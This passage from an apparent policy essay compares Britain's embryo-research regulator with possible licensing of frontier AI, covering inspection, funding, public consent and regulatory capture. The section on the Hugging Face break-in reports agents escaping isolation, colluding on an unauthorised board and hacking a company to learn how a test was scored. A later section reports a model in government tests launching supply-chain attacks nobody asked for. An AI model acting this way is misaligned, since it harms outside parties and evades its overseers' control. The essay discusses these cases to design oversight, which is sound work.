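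An embryo laboratory does its licensed work at one address, but a frontier developer may spread one training run over several data centres, rent some of them from cloud companies, and have engineers start the job from another country. An inspector at the developer's head office would not see the training run. The HFEA is beginning to have a similar problem as more fertility care moves online. Apricity, a virtual clinic without an HFEA licence, closed in December 2024, and some patients who had been planning treatment reported losing thousands of pounds. The HFEA could take no enforcement action because Apricity's services fell outside the Act. An AI law that licensed only the places where training happens would also not cover a company that rented someone else's model and ran thousands of agents on it.

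Inspectors can also check a clinic's records by counting its embryos. If the records show twelve in a freezer and the inspector finds eleven, something has gone wrong. Counting can't detect a copied model, because copying the weights leaves the original unchanged. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Finding the file where it should be doesn't show whether a second copy exists. The inspector would have to examine who had access to the weights and how much data had left the building, which is a security audit and needs different skills.

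Even a security audit is pointless once a developer has published a model's weights. No sanction can retrieve the copies, so the authority would have to do all its checks before publication and get them right the first time.

AI research compares most favourably with embryology on record-keeping. Computers can log every training job and every command an agent issues, in more detail than an embryologist could write down. But the logs are enormous, and the company being inspected keeps them. A statute could require developers to store the logs where staff cannot alter them, and make deleting them an offence.

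The person responsible is meant to supervise the work. An embryologist can follow each embryo through the day, and she either makes any significant change herself or sees it at the next check. A company that uses its own unreleased model to write software may have agents working all night, each taking hundreds of actions an hour. The named executive would be asleep for many of those actions and would have to rely on other software to stop the agents if something went wrong.

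The HFEA's licence holders are all in the United Kingdom. When patients go abroad for treatment, the HFEA can offer general advice about the risks but cannot inspect the clinic. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, though Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where a British inspector could visit. Without new powers over foreign firms, a British authority could inspect only a small part of the work it was licensing.

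### Chips, power and data centres

Training a frontier model still takes a very large building full of chips and a large supply of electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, first among operating sites in September, at about 946 megawatts. An inspector could count the chips in such a building and compare the total with the operator's purchase records, much as an HFEA inspector compares a freezer's contents with its inventory.

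A count of chips also limits what an operator can plausibly claim. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. The run then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and takes about 29 days to reach 10²⁶. If the operator can account for all but a few days of the year, the inspector can be fairly sure that no unlicensed run of that size took place there, but a missing month gives her good reason to ask more questions.

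An inspector cannot tell from the count what the chips were computing. The same machines can train models and answer customers' questions, so an operator could record a month of training as customer service. To tell the difference, an inspector would need the software logs or measurements of how the chips exchanged data. A developer could also split a training run between two countries and show each country's inspector only half of it.

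Physical inspection is also much better at detecting the training of a model than its later use. A finished model can run on a small fraction of the machines used to train it, so someone with a stolen copy could run it in an ordinary rented server room.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share models and data. METR published its investigation in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

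The attack lasted from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

A scheduled inspection would almost certainly have missed the attack. A one-day visit on a random date every two years has about a 3 in 730 chance of falling within a given three-day period. Even if an inspector came on a random weekday every week, the chance would be only one in five, because only one of the three days was a weekday. An inspector in the building at the time would have seen a hacking test in progress, which was what OpenAI's staff expected to see. She could have recognised the attack only by reading the agents' messages or watching the network traffic.

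An inspector's visit before the test might have helped more. The test depended on keeping the agents isolated, and a competent inspector could have checked this by trying to send a message from one agent to another or to an outside address. A clinic's inspector can similarly check a freezer alarm before the freezer fails. An AI licence could require an independent check of this kind before any test of hacking ability. The check would not be conclusive, because more than a thousand agents might find a way out that one inspector had missed.

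Inspection after the event worked well. The records survived, and METR could reconstruct who had done what. But METR has no legal powers and could investigate only because OpenAI cooperated. Under an HFEA-style statute, inspectors could have investigated without OpenAI's consent.

The incident also bears on what a licence should cover. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while OpenAI was running a safety test, so a law that covered only training and release would not have applied.

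### Monitoring and resident evaluators

If visits are too infrequent, an authority could require continuous monitoring by software that checks logs as they are written and stops an agent that does something forbidden. Such software can react within seconds, even at night, but it can raise false alarms. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case, someone would have had 700 to review. At two minutes each, that would take more than 23 hours, about half as long as the attack. The company could raise the alarm threshold to save staff time, but the software would then miss more forbidden actions.

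Anthropic and OpenAI have promised something closer to permanent inspection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*.

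A resident evaluator can learn things that no log contains. She might hear over lunch that a team is about to give a model access to a new system, and ask whether anyone has tested it first. She can also judge whether an odd message is a threat or a joke. But she cannot read 70,000 messages in a weekend, so she would still need the monitoring software. Working beside the same colleagues every day may make her reluctant to cause them trouble.

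An evaluator working inside a company under a voluntary pledge would be in a much weaker position than an HFEA inspector. She could stay only as long as the company wanted her, while the inspector enters by right and reports to a committee that can suspend the licence. A statute could make the evaluator's presence a condition of the company's licence. It would have to settle who appoints and pays the evaluators, what they may see, and whether they can stop a training run themselves or must call the regulator. Parliament would have a precedent in the American nuclear regulator, which has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s.

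### What the specialists would cost

The HFEA spent £8.8 million in 2025-26. Its median pay was £46,750, and its chief executive earned between £165,000 and £170,000. About 85 per cent of its funding came from fees and bank interest, and nearly all the fees were charged per treatment cycle.

Research establishments contribute almost none of the HFEA's fee income. Even if all 19 had applied in the same year and paid the top fee of £750, the HFEA would have received £14,250, about 0.2 per cent of the total. In effect, fertility patients, most of whom pay for their own treatment, also pay for the oversight of embryo research. Relying on treatment fees also leaves the HFEA short of money when clinics carry out fewer treatments than expected. This happened in 2025-26, and the HFEA had to delay recruitment, put off other spending and ask the Department of Health and Social Care to help with the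 shortfall.

An AI authority that licensed only frontier research would have no large, routine trade to subsidise it, so it would need money from taxation or from a substantial fee for each training run. A developer spending hundreds of millions of pounds on a run could easily afford the fee, but the authority would then depend on a handful of firms for its income.

UK AISI's spending is a better guide than the HFEA's to what an AI authority would cost. In 2025 AISI reported funding of £66 million a year, more than seven times what the HFEA now spends, and advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. The top of that range is about three times the HFEA's median pay. Hiring 40 specialists at £145,000 each would cost an AI authority about £8.2 million a year, if its pension and tax costs were in the same proportion to pay as the HFEA's. That is nearly the HFEA's whole budget, and it excludes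 computing and legal costs.

The money does buy useful evidence, including test results that a visit to OpenAI's offices could not have produced. In September 2026 UK AISI reported on its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which it had run before the model's release with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The main result, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), was that in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs the model completed an attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its instructions, by tampering with software that others would install. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent.

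But UK AISI only tests models. A licensing authority would need testers as good as AISI's, as well as people to process applications, investigate incidents, hear appeals and defend its decisions in court. It would have trouble keeping them because it would be competing for staff with the companies it regulated, whereas the HFEA loses IT staff to ordinary private employers.

A cheap regulator could be a security risk. In 2025-26 the HFEA's internal auditors gave its cyber security only "limited" assurance, the second lowest of their four ratings, and told it to develop and rehearse plans for recovering from an attack. It has since updated the plans. The HFEA holds very sensitive information about patients and donors, but an AI authority with copies of unreleased models would attract much more capable thieves. It could avoid keeping copies by testing each model on the developer's machines.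 The developer might then show the testers one model and use another, so the testers should record a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's weights that changes if anyone alters them. An inspector could later recalculate the code from the model in use and check whether it matched.

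## What consultations and surveys show about public consent

A well-funded AI authority with good inspectors could still fail if the people who lost by its decisions refused to accept them. Embryo research has had that acceptance in Britain for 35 years, although some people believe it kills human beings. The HFEA may have inherited this acceptance from Warnock's public inquiry or from free votes in Parliament (in which parties let their members vote as they think right), or it may have earned it by deciding in the open with members from outside medicine and science.

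### Parliament changed its mind before the HFEA existed

The House of Commons has held several free votes on embryo research, and the results give a rough record of when opinion there changed.

| Vote | Question | For the research or treatment | Against | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1985 | Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research | 66 | 238 | 22% |
| April 1990 | Whether to allow research under licence | 364 | 193 | 65% |
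| December 2000 | Whether to add purposes for stem cell research | 366 | 174 | 68% |
| May 2008 | Whether to ban embryos that mix human and animal material | 336 | 176 | 66% |
| February 2015 | Whether to permit mitochondrial donation | 382 | 128 | 75% |

By far the largest change came between 1985 and 1990, so the HFEA, which started work in 1991, can't have caused it. Warnock's report can't have caused it alone, because it had been out for seven months when Powell won his majority for a bill that later ran out of time. Over the next five years, scientists set up their voluntary licensing authority and campaigned hard for the research. A few days before the 1990 vote, doctors in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos they had tested for inherited disease, so members had a practical benefit to consider as well as the principle.

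The figures warrant some caution because the questions differed, fewer than half of all MPs voted in 1985, and MPs are not a sample of the public.

Warnock's committee did not reach a consensus itself. Three of its 16 members opposed all research on embryos, and four more opposed creating embryos for research. The report printed their dissents alongside the majority's proposals, which gave Parliament a definite scheme to vote on and an honest account of who objected. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics attributes the Act's success and longevity to the ethical foundations in that report. The Council conducts ethical inquiries itself, so it may be inclined to think well of them, but the dates fit its explanation better than one that credits the HFEA.

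The HFEA may have helped sustain the settlement. The rise from 65 to 75 per cent after 1990 could reflect growing confidence in the regulator, but it could equally reflect the spread of IVF, which by 2015 had given a great many voters a child, niece or grandchild. The HFEA publishes its board papers, but few people outside the field probably read them. The July set runs to 89 pages (HFEA, 2026).

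### Open consultations and the people who answer them

In 2012 ministers asked the HFEA to find out what people thought of mitochondrial donation. Small groups met twice in each of three cities, interviewers questioned a representative sample of just under 1,000 people, and about 1,800 people filled in an open questionnaire. The HFEA also held public meetings and a focus group for patients. In March 2013 it told ministers that there was general support for the treatment, provided that it was safe enough and regulated.

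The Department of Health then held an open consultation on its draft regulations in 2014. It received about 1,850 responses, and roughly 60 per cent of them opposed the regulations. Ministers went ahead, and the Commons approved the regulations by three to one. Opponents could fairly question the purpose of the consultation. An open consultation can alert officials to arguments they had missed and show who cares enough to respond. People who write to a government department about mitochondria are unusual, though, and there is no reason to think that their views match the country's.

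The HFEA's 2023 consultation on changing the 1990 Act was also open to everyone. In *A Briefing on the Human Fertilisation & Embryology Authority (HFEA) Consultation* (2023), the Catholic Anscombe Bioethics Centre advised readers with little time to disagree strongly with four proposals, on consent to treatment, consent to research, experimental treatments and "future-proofing" the Act, and to leave the other questions blank. If, for example, 600 of 1,000 other respondents had agreed with one of those proposals, 500 readers following this advice would have reduced the share agreeing from 60 to 40 per cent.

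A percentage from such a consultation mostly measures how well each side organised. There is nothing improper in this, and supporters of embryo research took part too. The Progress Educational Trust, for example, records its own submission in *Modernising the Regulation of Fertility Treatment and Research Involving Human Embryos*.

### A poll of people who had not thought about it

Pollsters avoid this problem by choosing whom to ask. Ipsos' *Fertility, Embryo Research and Genome Editing* describes an online survey of 2,217 UK adults aged 18 to 75, conducted in February 2026. The Progress Educational Trust, which grew out of the 1980s campaign for embryo research, commissioned the survey. Ipsos set quotas for age, gender, region and working status, and weighted the answers to match the population. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points.

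Ipsos asked whether the 14-day rule was too long, too short or about right. In the UK, 56 per cent chose "about right", 11 per cent chose "too short", and 25 per cent did not know or would not say, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to European survey on fertility care, embryo research*. That leaves about 8 per cent for "too long".

However, the tables from Ipsos (2026) show that Ipsos asked this question only of people who supported embryo research or were neutral about it, which left out the people most likely to think 14 days too long. If those left out made up 15 per cent of the sample, for example, the 56 per cent would be equivalent to about 48 per cent of all adults.

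Scientists disagreed about what the answers meant. Ying Cheong, a professor at Southampton and the person responsible for a licensed research laboratory, saw a "clear public mandate" to revisit the limit, because people with a view favoured extending it if that meant better treatments. But when the question didn't mention treatments, five times as many people thought the limit about right as thought it too short, so the mandate seems to depend on mentioning them. Naomi Moris of the Francis Crick Institute concluded that the public needed much more discussion of the rule before anyone changed it, which fits the finding that a quarter of people had no opinion.

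Another pair of answers suggests that people did not hold their views firmly. Fifty-two per cent supported editing an embryo's genes to treat a congenital disease in a pregnancy, but only 48 per cent supported editing embryos for research, which doctors would need before they could offer the treatment safely. Alena Pance, a geneticist at the University of Hertfordshire, wondered whether respondents had received any background information before answering. A poll shows what people think without preparation, which ministers need to know because most voters will never study the subject, but it does not show what people would accept after hearing the arguments. The topics that Ipsos lists do not include trust in the regulator, so the survey cannot show whether anyone's support depends on the HFEA.

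### Panels that learn first

In 2023 the Human Developmental Biology Initiative (HDBI), a group of embryo scientists, and Sciencewise, a publicly funded programme, brought 70 people together for more than 15 hours to discuss human embryo research. The Babraham Institute (2023), one of the research institutes involved, reported that few had considered the subject before. By the end most supported "some form of extension or modification" of the 14-day rule, according to the project's press release, *Public support for extending the 14-day rule on human embryo research* (2023). Their conditions included respect for the embryo and continued robust regulation.

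That is far from 11 per cent. Learning about miscarriage and congenital disease may well change people's minds, but there are simpler explanations. "Some form of extension or modification" covers much more than "too short", and scientists who would benefit from a longer limit had helped to commission the dialogue. The press release itself calls the findings an initial snapshot.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' exercise is larger and more careful. Its *Citizens’ Summit to explore public views on future of the ‘14-day rule’* (2026) announced that more than 100 people would spend 25 hours over six sessions learning about the science and the law, deliberating and reaching conclusions. Another 135 people had already taken part in "Community Conversations", aimed at groups whom medical researchers often miss and at people with relevant personal experience. Participants in the dialogue also encountered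 fictional scenes. In one of the nine audio versions on the Council's *Public dialogue* page, a father and daughter discuss how far their Christian faith should decide where the limit is set.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule* describes how the Council tried to avoid filling the Summit with enthusiasts. Ipsos drew the members from a panel of 25,000 people it had recruited at random, and nobody could volunteer. Each member received £540, plus help with childcare and travel, so that people could afford to attend. Outside evaluators observed the process, and an oversight group that included embryo researchers, a fertility charity's chief executive and a consultant on faith checked the materials for balance.

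The members did not vote. The Council wanted to learn their reasons and priorities, and the press might have reported a vote by 100 people as the nation's opinion. Without a vote, however, somebody has to decide which views were common and which were rare. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *14-day rule for Human Embryo Research Public Dialogue Oversight Group Meeting 5* (2026), the minutes of an April meeting, shows that the group worried about this. The group asked how Ipsos would weight the themes and whether participants had changed their minds. It also wanted the report to include the views of people who would lower the limit or abolish it. Ipsos told the group that values in the Summit and the Community Conversations were strongly aligned, but people who share a value such as respect for the embryo can still disagree about whether the limit should be 14 or 28 days.

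The Council first promised its findings for summer 2026 and then for the autumn. They had apparently not appeared by early December, so the best-designed study of British opinion on the rule cannot yet be used as evidence.

An earlier Council panel, on assisted dying, did vote. *Citizens’ jury that backed assisted suicide law not “impartial”, campaigners warn*, from the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children, reports that 17 of the 28 jurors favoured a change in the law at the start and 20 at the end. The initial majority does not prove the jury was biased, as campaigners claimed, because a jury that mirrored a country already in favour would also start with one. The net gain after 24 hours of evidence was three people, which shows how little a small panel can establish about persuasion.

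### Those who never agreed

The Anscombe Bioethics Centre opposes experiments on human embryos of any age. It holds that a human embryo is a human being in the first stage of life, that destroying one is homicide in the moral sense, and that a law recognising this would have prohibited such experiments altogether. On this view, the 14-day rule permits killing up to a deadline, and majority support for the deadline does not affect whether the killing is wrong.

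The centre also makes an argument that people who reject its premise can assess. The embryo is supposed to have a "special status" in British law, yet the HFEA's consultation contained nothing about replacing embryos in research or reducing the number destroyed, as scientists are expected to do with laboratory animals. Instead, the HFEA complained that too few embryos were available. The Act's necessity test partly answers this argument, but it applies to one project at a time and sets no target for the total.

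The HFEA's membership gives the centre another reason to complain. In 2002 Suzi Leather, then its chair, told an American presidential council that no member of the HFEA opposed embryo research. She said that such views deserved respect but were "outwith the moral consensus in the UK at the moment", and that a member who opposed everything would stop the body from making decisions. Her practical point is sound, because someone who would refuse every application adds nothing to a discussion of the 40th embryo in a particular project. But excluding opponents also means that open decisions by lay members could reassure only people who had already accepted the research. In the same year the previous chair, Ruth Deech, said that the HFEA's decision on tissue typing "protects Members of Parliament from direct involvement", but a Commons committee did not think that MPs needed this protection.

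The centre accuses the HFEA of campaigning for changes to the law it exists to apply, including wider powers for itself. The centre's case rests almost entirely on the HFEA's own minutes, board papers and speeches. The HFEA's openness therefore gave its opponents evidence and a fair chance to use it, but did not win their agreement.

Many people who object to embryo research nonetheless live with the Act. They bring court cases and answer consultations, and the Act requires little of them. Section 38 lets anyone with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in the work, and no couple has to donate an embryo. But someone who thinks a frontier AI training run might end in disaster cannot opt out of the risk, so an AI authority would have to ask more of objectors than the HFEA does.

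### British opinion on AI

Large majorities in Britain want AI regulated. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025). Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 per cent in the previous survey. Eighty-eight per cent thought it important that government or regulators, not only companies, be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

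In January 2025, YouGov put more specific proposals to 2,344 adults in a poll for ControlAI. Eighty-seven per cent backed a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them, and 60 per cent favoured banning the development of AI smarter than humans. ControlAI campaigns for such laws and the Progress Educational Trust supports embryo research, so both had an interest in the answers.

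The figures of 72, 87 and 88 per cent are well above the 56 per cent who called the 14-day rule about right, but the questions behind them were easier. Few people will say that regulators should be powerless against a product that poses "a risk of serious harm", because the wording already assumes the harm. "Prove safe" sounds reasonable when what counts as proof is left undefined. Both questions also concern products that people use or companies release, while an HFEA for AI would license the research. A fairer question would be whether a company should need official permission for a large training run even if the wait delayed a useful medicine by a year. The question on banning smarter-than-human AI is closer to one about research, and it included something that people would have to give up. Support for the ban was 60 per cent, 27 points below the 87 per cent figure.

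Both surveys came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and opinion may have hardened since.

Public panels could show which trade-offs people would accept. In November 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data brought 11 members of the public to events around the government's AI summit and asked for their recommendations. That group was too small to represent the country, but the Nuffield Council's design would suit AI well. Its panel members would be randomly selected, paid, and given 25 hours to consider scenes from several possible futures. With AI, critics would examine the briefing materials even more closely, because the experts who wrote them would disagree about the facts.

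### Disagreements that a date cannot settle

A Catholic bishop and an embryologist can agree about everything that happens in an embryo by day 14 and still disagree about whether anyone may destroy it. Evidence will not settle that disagreement, so it has to be settled politically. The 14-day rule gave each side part of what it wanted, and both knew exactly what they had conceded. Researchers could work on embryos for two weeks, and opponents got a law that made going further punishable by prison.

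Much of the dispute about frontier AI is over how likely a catastrophe is, not over whether it would be terrible. Suppose one person puts the chance from a given model at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 100,000. They could split the difference, but the ordinary average is about 1 in 20, while the midpoint in orders of magnitude is 1 in 1,000. More importantly, their agreeing on a number does not change how the model behaves. A rule designed for a risk of 1 in 1,000 would be reckless if the first person is right and wasteful if the second is.

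People who disagree about facts can still agree on a rule while expecting different things from it. For example, a law might require a company to stop training more capable models if independent testers found that its current one attacked outside systems without instructions. Someone who thinks the danger is remote would expect the law to have almost no effect, while someone who thinks it is close would expect the law to halt training soon. No rule of that sort could reconcile the bishop and the embryologist, because their disagreement does not depend on a test result.

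The two sides would still have to agree beforehand on the test, and METR's measurements for a single model ranged from 11 hours to over 270. Waiting for experience would not replace that test. If the true chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, there would still be about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one, so a decade without a catastrophe should hardly change the estimate of anyone who had put the risk at that level.

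The contrast is not complete, because the embryo debate was partly factual and the AI debate is partly moral. The committee asked when an embryo might begin to feel pain, and the news of embryo testing in 1990 mattered because it showed that the research could prevent disease. In the AI debate, two people who both put the risk at 1 in 1,000 may disagree about whether a company should be allowed to impose it on everyone else for the sake of new medicines, or for profit.

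An inquiry like Warnock's, or a citizens' panel, could help settle the moral question of how much risk is acceptable. Members of the public can say as well as anyone how much risk they would accept and in return for what, but they are badly placed to estimate the risk, and a panel's average guess would carry no authority. Parliament could therefore set the standard of acceptable risk in statute after a public inquiry, and leave the measurement to testers whose methods outsiders can check. Measurement would be the weak point, since a standard of 1 in 1,000 means little if nobody can tell whether a model meets it.

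### Whether clear rules brought investment

Harding's claim that legal clarity helped investment matters here because it gives doubters a reason to consent to a licensing law: the investment it attracts might outweigh its costs. The claim is plausible, since a laboratory will hesitate to hire embryologists if Parliament may ban their work next year, as it nearly did in 1985. Testing it would require figures for investment in the field before and after 1990, and evidence from similar countries that made different choices.

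Germany's Embryo Protection Act took effect in 1991, the year the HFEA opened. It is at least as clear as the British law, but it forbids research that destroys embryos. The Dutch rules were also clear, but until the vote of November 2026 they confined scientists to embryos left over from IVF, which, as Infobae explains, were already too developed for anyone to study the first hours after fertilisation. If British law attracted money, it was probably because it permitted research and made that permission hard to withdraw, not just because it was clear.

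The United States had neither a national licensing body nor a settled policy. Kheriaty's *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, an opponent's account, describes a de facto moratorium on federal funding until 1993, then a 1996 law, renewed every year since, against funding research that destroys embryos. The restriction applied only to federal funds. Scientists at the University of Wisconsin derived the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, and California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004. In 2016, one team in Cambridge and another in New York finally grew embryos to day 12 and beyond. Clear rules were evidently not essential to this work. They may still be useful, because America is much larger and richer than Britain, which could have made up for the lack of them.

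Britain also had other advantages. Its scientists had produced the first IVF baby 12 years before the Act, and public and charitable funders supported biology on a large scale. Patients who wanted children were willing to pay for treatment, which would have drawn money into clinics under most laws. In comments for the Science Media Centre, Norah Fogarty of King's College London, who has worked on embryo editing, credits the licensing system but says that realising its advantage will take sustained government investment. Cheong notes that few patients donate embryos to research and few clinics take part in donation programmes, a shortage that no statute has fixed.

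The size of the field does not suggest a boom either. The HFEA had 24 licensed research projects in 2010, and 19 establishments held research licences in 2024/25. Projects and establishments are different units, and a few excellent laboratories can matter more than many ordinary ones, but a large inflow of money should have had a more visible effect on these figures.

The claim is even weaker for AI. Embryologists in the 1980s faced a real prospect of a ban, which the Act removed. Frontier developers have raised enormous sums without any licensing law, so a licence would add a hurdle where investors now see none. A licence might still reassure hospitals or banks that hesitate to buy AI systems, which is closer to Mulgan's argument about trust. However, the record of embryo regulation doesn't measure that effect.

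## Whether the firms would capture the body that licenses them

Some people think regulatory capture would ruin an AI licensing body. A company that holds a licence may come to value it as an obstacle to rivals. The authority that issued the licence may depend on that company for money, staff and information, and may gradually adopt its view of what is reasonable. The HFEA has worked closely with fertility clinics for 35 years, so its record is a good place to look for signs of capture.

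### How capture works

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually get the regulation they want, because the state can do things for them that they can't, such as keeping out newcomers, holding back substitutes for their products and fixing prices. A few firms will organise to get these favours when each stands to gain millions, but customers who each lose a few pounds will not organise to stop them.

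One of Stigler's tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because lorries were taking their freight, while farmers who owned lorries wanted high ones. He found that limits tended to be higher where farms had more lorries, and where railways carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from lorries.

Later writers put more weight on what regulators know, where they have worked and whom they mix with. The law professor James Kwak calls the last of these "cultural capture". An observer could look for signs of each in a licensing body.

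| Mechanism | How it works | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated interests | A few firms gain a lot from a decision, and the public loses a little | Rules soften over time, and only the firms notice |
| Entry barriers | A licence costs a newcomer more in proportion to its size | Established firms support stricter rules, and few new firms appear |
| Control of information | The regulator knows what the firms tell it | It checks what the firms already measure and learns of problems late |
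| Movement of staff | Officials come from the firms or hope to work for them | Officials go easy on likely employers |
| Shared outlook | Officials and firms have the same training and friends | Officials take firms' difficulties seriously and dismiss outsiders' complaints |

A regulator can be weak without being captured. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss use "capture" only for cases in which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest. Showing capture under that definition requires evidence of what the firms did to turn regulation in their favour, as well as evidence that they benefited.

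### Who sits on the HFEA and who pays for it

The 1990 Act bars doctors, and anyone who has worked with embryos or funded embryo research, from chairing the HFEA. People from those groups must make up at least a third but fewer than half of the other members. On a board with a chair and 13 other members, that means five or six people. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority Meeting 20 November 2024* (2024) lists nine lay members and five professionals.

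The professionals often have close ties to the clinics. According to HFEA's *Authority meeting minutes* (2021), two members in May 2021 were persons responsible at licensed clinics, so they were legally answerable to the body they sat on. A third worked as a clinician at a licensed clinic and a fourth as a counsellor. In November 2024 one member declared that she held a licence. HFEA's *Minutes of the Authority meeting on 19 November 2025* (2025) shows that most of the interests declared a year later were consultancy or advisory work in the fertility sector.

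Declaring an interest lets colleagues allow for it but does not remove it, so these members' decisions are better evidence of whether they favour clinics. Tim Child, who declared consultancy work for the fertility sector overseas, chairs the committee that rates add-ons. In 2025 it gave its red rating to two treatments that use platelet-rich plasma, a product made from the patient's own blood, because the evidence that they worked was poor and hardly anyone had studied their safety. Clinics that sell the treatments gained nothing from those ratings, which counts against the idea that professionals on the board simply protect whatever clinics sell. A few ratings cannot rule out the subtler possibility that these members share the clinics' outlook.

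Fees from the sector normally provide about 95 per cent of the HFEA's income, although a larger government grant reduced the share in 2025-26. In November 2025 the HFEA's members agreed to seek an increase in the fee for an IVF cycle from £100 to £120. They noted that the rise was small compared with the price of treatment, and one warned that the HFEA would have to explain it sensitively to patients. Clinics pay the fee, but the HFEA has acknowledged that some list it on patients' bills, where it looks like a tax on treatment. *House of Lords debate* (2026), an HFEA briefing for peers, reports that some unlicensed online firms also include an "HFEA regulatory fee" in their price lists.

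The design of a fee can favour large firms. BioNews' *IVF licence fees could hit patients* reported that in 2002 the HFEA wanted to raise an extra £2.5 million a year. It proposed to increase the set-up and annual charges steeply but keep the charge per cycle at about £40 to limit the effect on patients. A fixed annual fee of £12,000 adds £120 a cycle at a clinic that carries out 100 cycles a year, but only £12 at one that carries out 1,000. The present system, which raises nearly all its money from charges per cycle, is less of a burden on small clinics.

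Paying fees gives individual clinics little influence over the HFEA. It licenses 107 establishments to treat patients, so the average one contributes less than 1 per cent of fee income, and none can lawfully refuse to pay. Because this income depends on the number of treatments, the HFEA might be slow to discourage unnecessary IVF, though nothing in its minutes suggests that it has been.

The minutes also show how much the HFEA cares about its relations with clinics. It surveys them after inspections, and 24 replied after the 88 inspections of 2024-25. About 80 per cent of their answers were positive, but a quarter of respondents disagreed with the inspectors' findings, which worried one member. Inspectors do make mistakes, and universal approval from clinics would have been more worrying than some disagreement, though an observer looking for cultural capture might still find the member's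 concern suspicious.

### Complaints from both sides

Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026) reproduces the official record of a House of Lords debate in which one critic accused the HFEA of hampering good scientists and others regretted that it could not stop bad practice. Lord Winston, a pioneer of embryo testing, recalled that inspectors had called his research laboratory the best they had visited. A year later, he said, the laboratory had changed nothing but got a terrible report. He blamed a different set of examiners, some of whom worked in private practice and were, in his view, jealous. His closest colleague gave up embryo research as a result.

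If Winston is right, competitors used an inspection to damage a rival, which would be a form of capture even though it made the regulator harsher. However, he gave no date, the debate includes no account from the inspectors, and two inspectors can disagree about a laboratory for reasons other than jealousy. Even if he is wrong, AI licensing could carry the same risk, because an authority short of experts might borrow them from other developers, and those experts would then be inspecting their employer's competitor.

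Neither Winston nor Baroness Deech, who used to chair the HFEA, is a neutral judge of it. Winston considered it "no longer fit for purpose" and said that specialists abroad laughed at it. Deech replied that other countries had admired and copied it.

Baroness Gerada, a GP, thought the law left the HFEA too weak, and called its ratings for IVF add-ons "a regulatory sticking plaster on a structural legislative wound". She described Sarah, a composite of many patients she had seen, whose clinic offered her embryo glue, immune therapies, time-lapse imaging, supplements and acupuncture on top of IVF. After each failed cycle the clinic suggested something new. Sarah and her partner spent nearly £30,000 and had no baby.

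The speakers who raised the subject blamed this weakness on the statute rather than on capture, though clinics that sell add-ons profit from it. The Act doesn't mention patient protection, which makes it hard for the HFEA to write enforceable rules about what clinics sell. The government accepts that there is a gap. A minister told the Lords that the Act "does not currently provide powers to ban add-ons", according to Westminster Brief's *IVF Treatment*.

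The HFEA has also asked for powers that clinics have little reason to want, which a captured board would not be expected to do. In November 2024 its members, including the one who held a licence, backed fines, formal warnings and a lower threshold for suspending a licence, though some worried that clinics would pass the fines on to patients. In the 2026 debate Baroness Nargund, an HFEA member whom another peer described as the founder and medical director of a fertility clinic, called for fines and for a duty to protect patients that would help the HFEA act on add-ons.

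A less flattering explanation is that regulators like having more power. The HFEA's request to regulate online fertility services would also suit the clinics it already licenses, because those services compete with them for some of their business. Stigler would have predicted that an industry would want the state to restrain such substitutes. But the patients whom Apricity left stranded had good reason to want the same rule, so a rule that helps established firms may still be a good one.

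The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers, is a clearer case of a regulator that did not use a power it had. It is a private body, funded by the brokers and supervised by a federal agency. It gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" as a warning to investors. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although SLCG, a securities litigation consultancy, thought that at least 13 deserved it. SLCG may gain from finding fault with brokers. Even so, FINRA, unlike the HFEA, cannot blame its inaction on a gap in the statute.

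### What changes with AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed FINRA as the model for regulating his own industry. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he called for an American standards body that would be funded mostly by industry and would test frontier models, including his company's. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The leading companies would help design the first tests. The body would later write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them.

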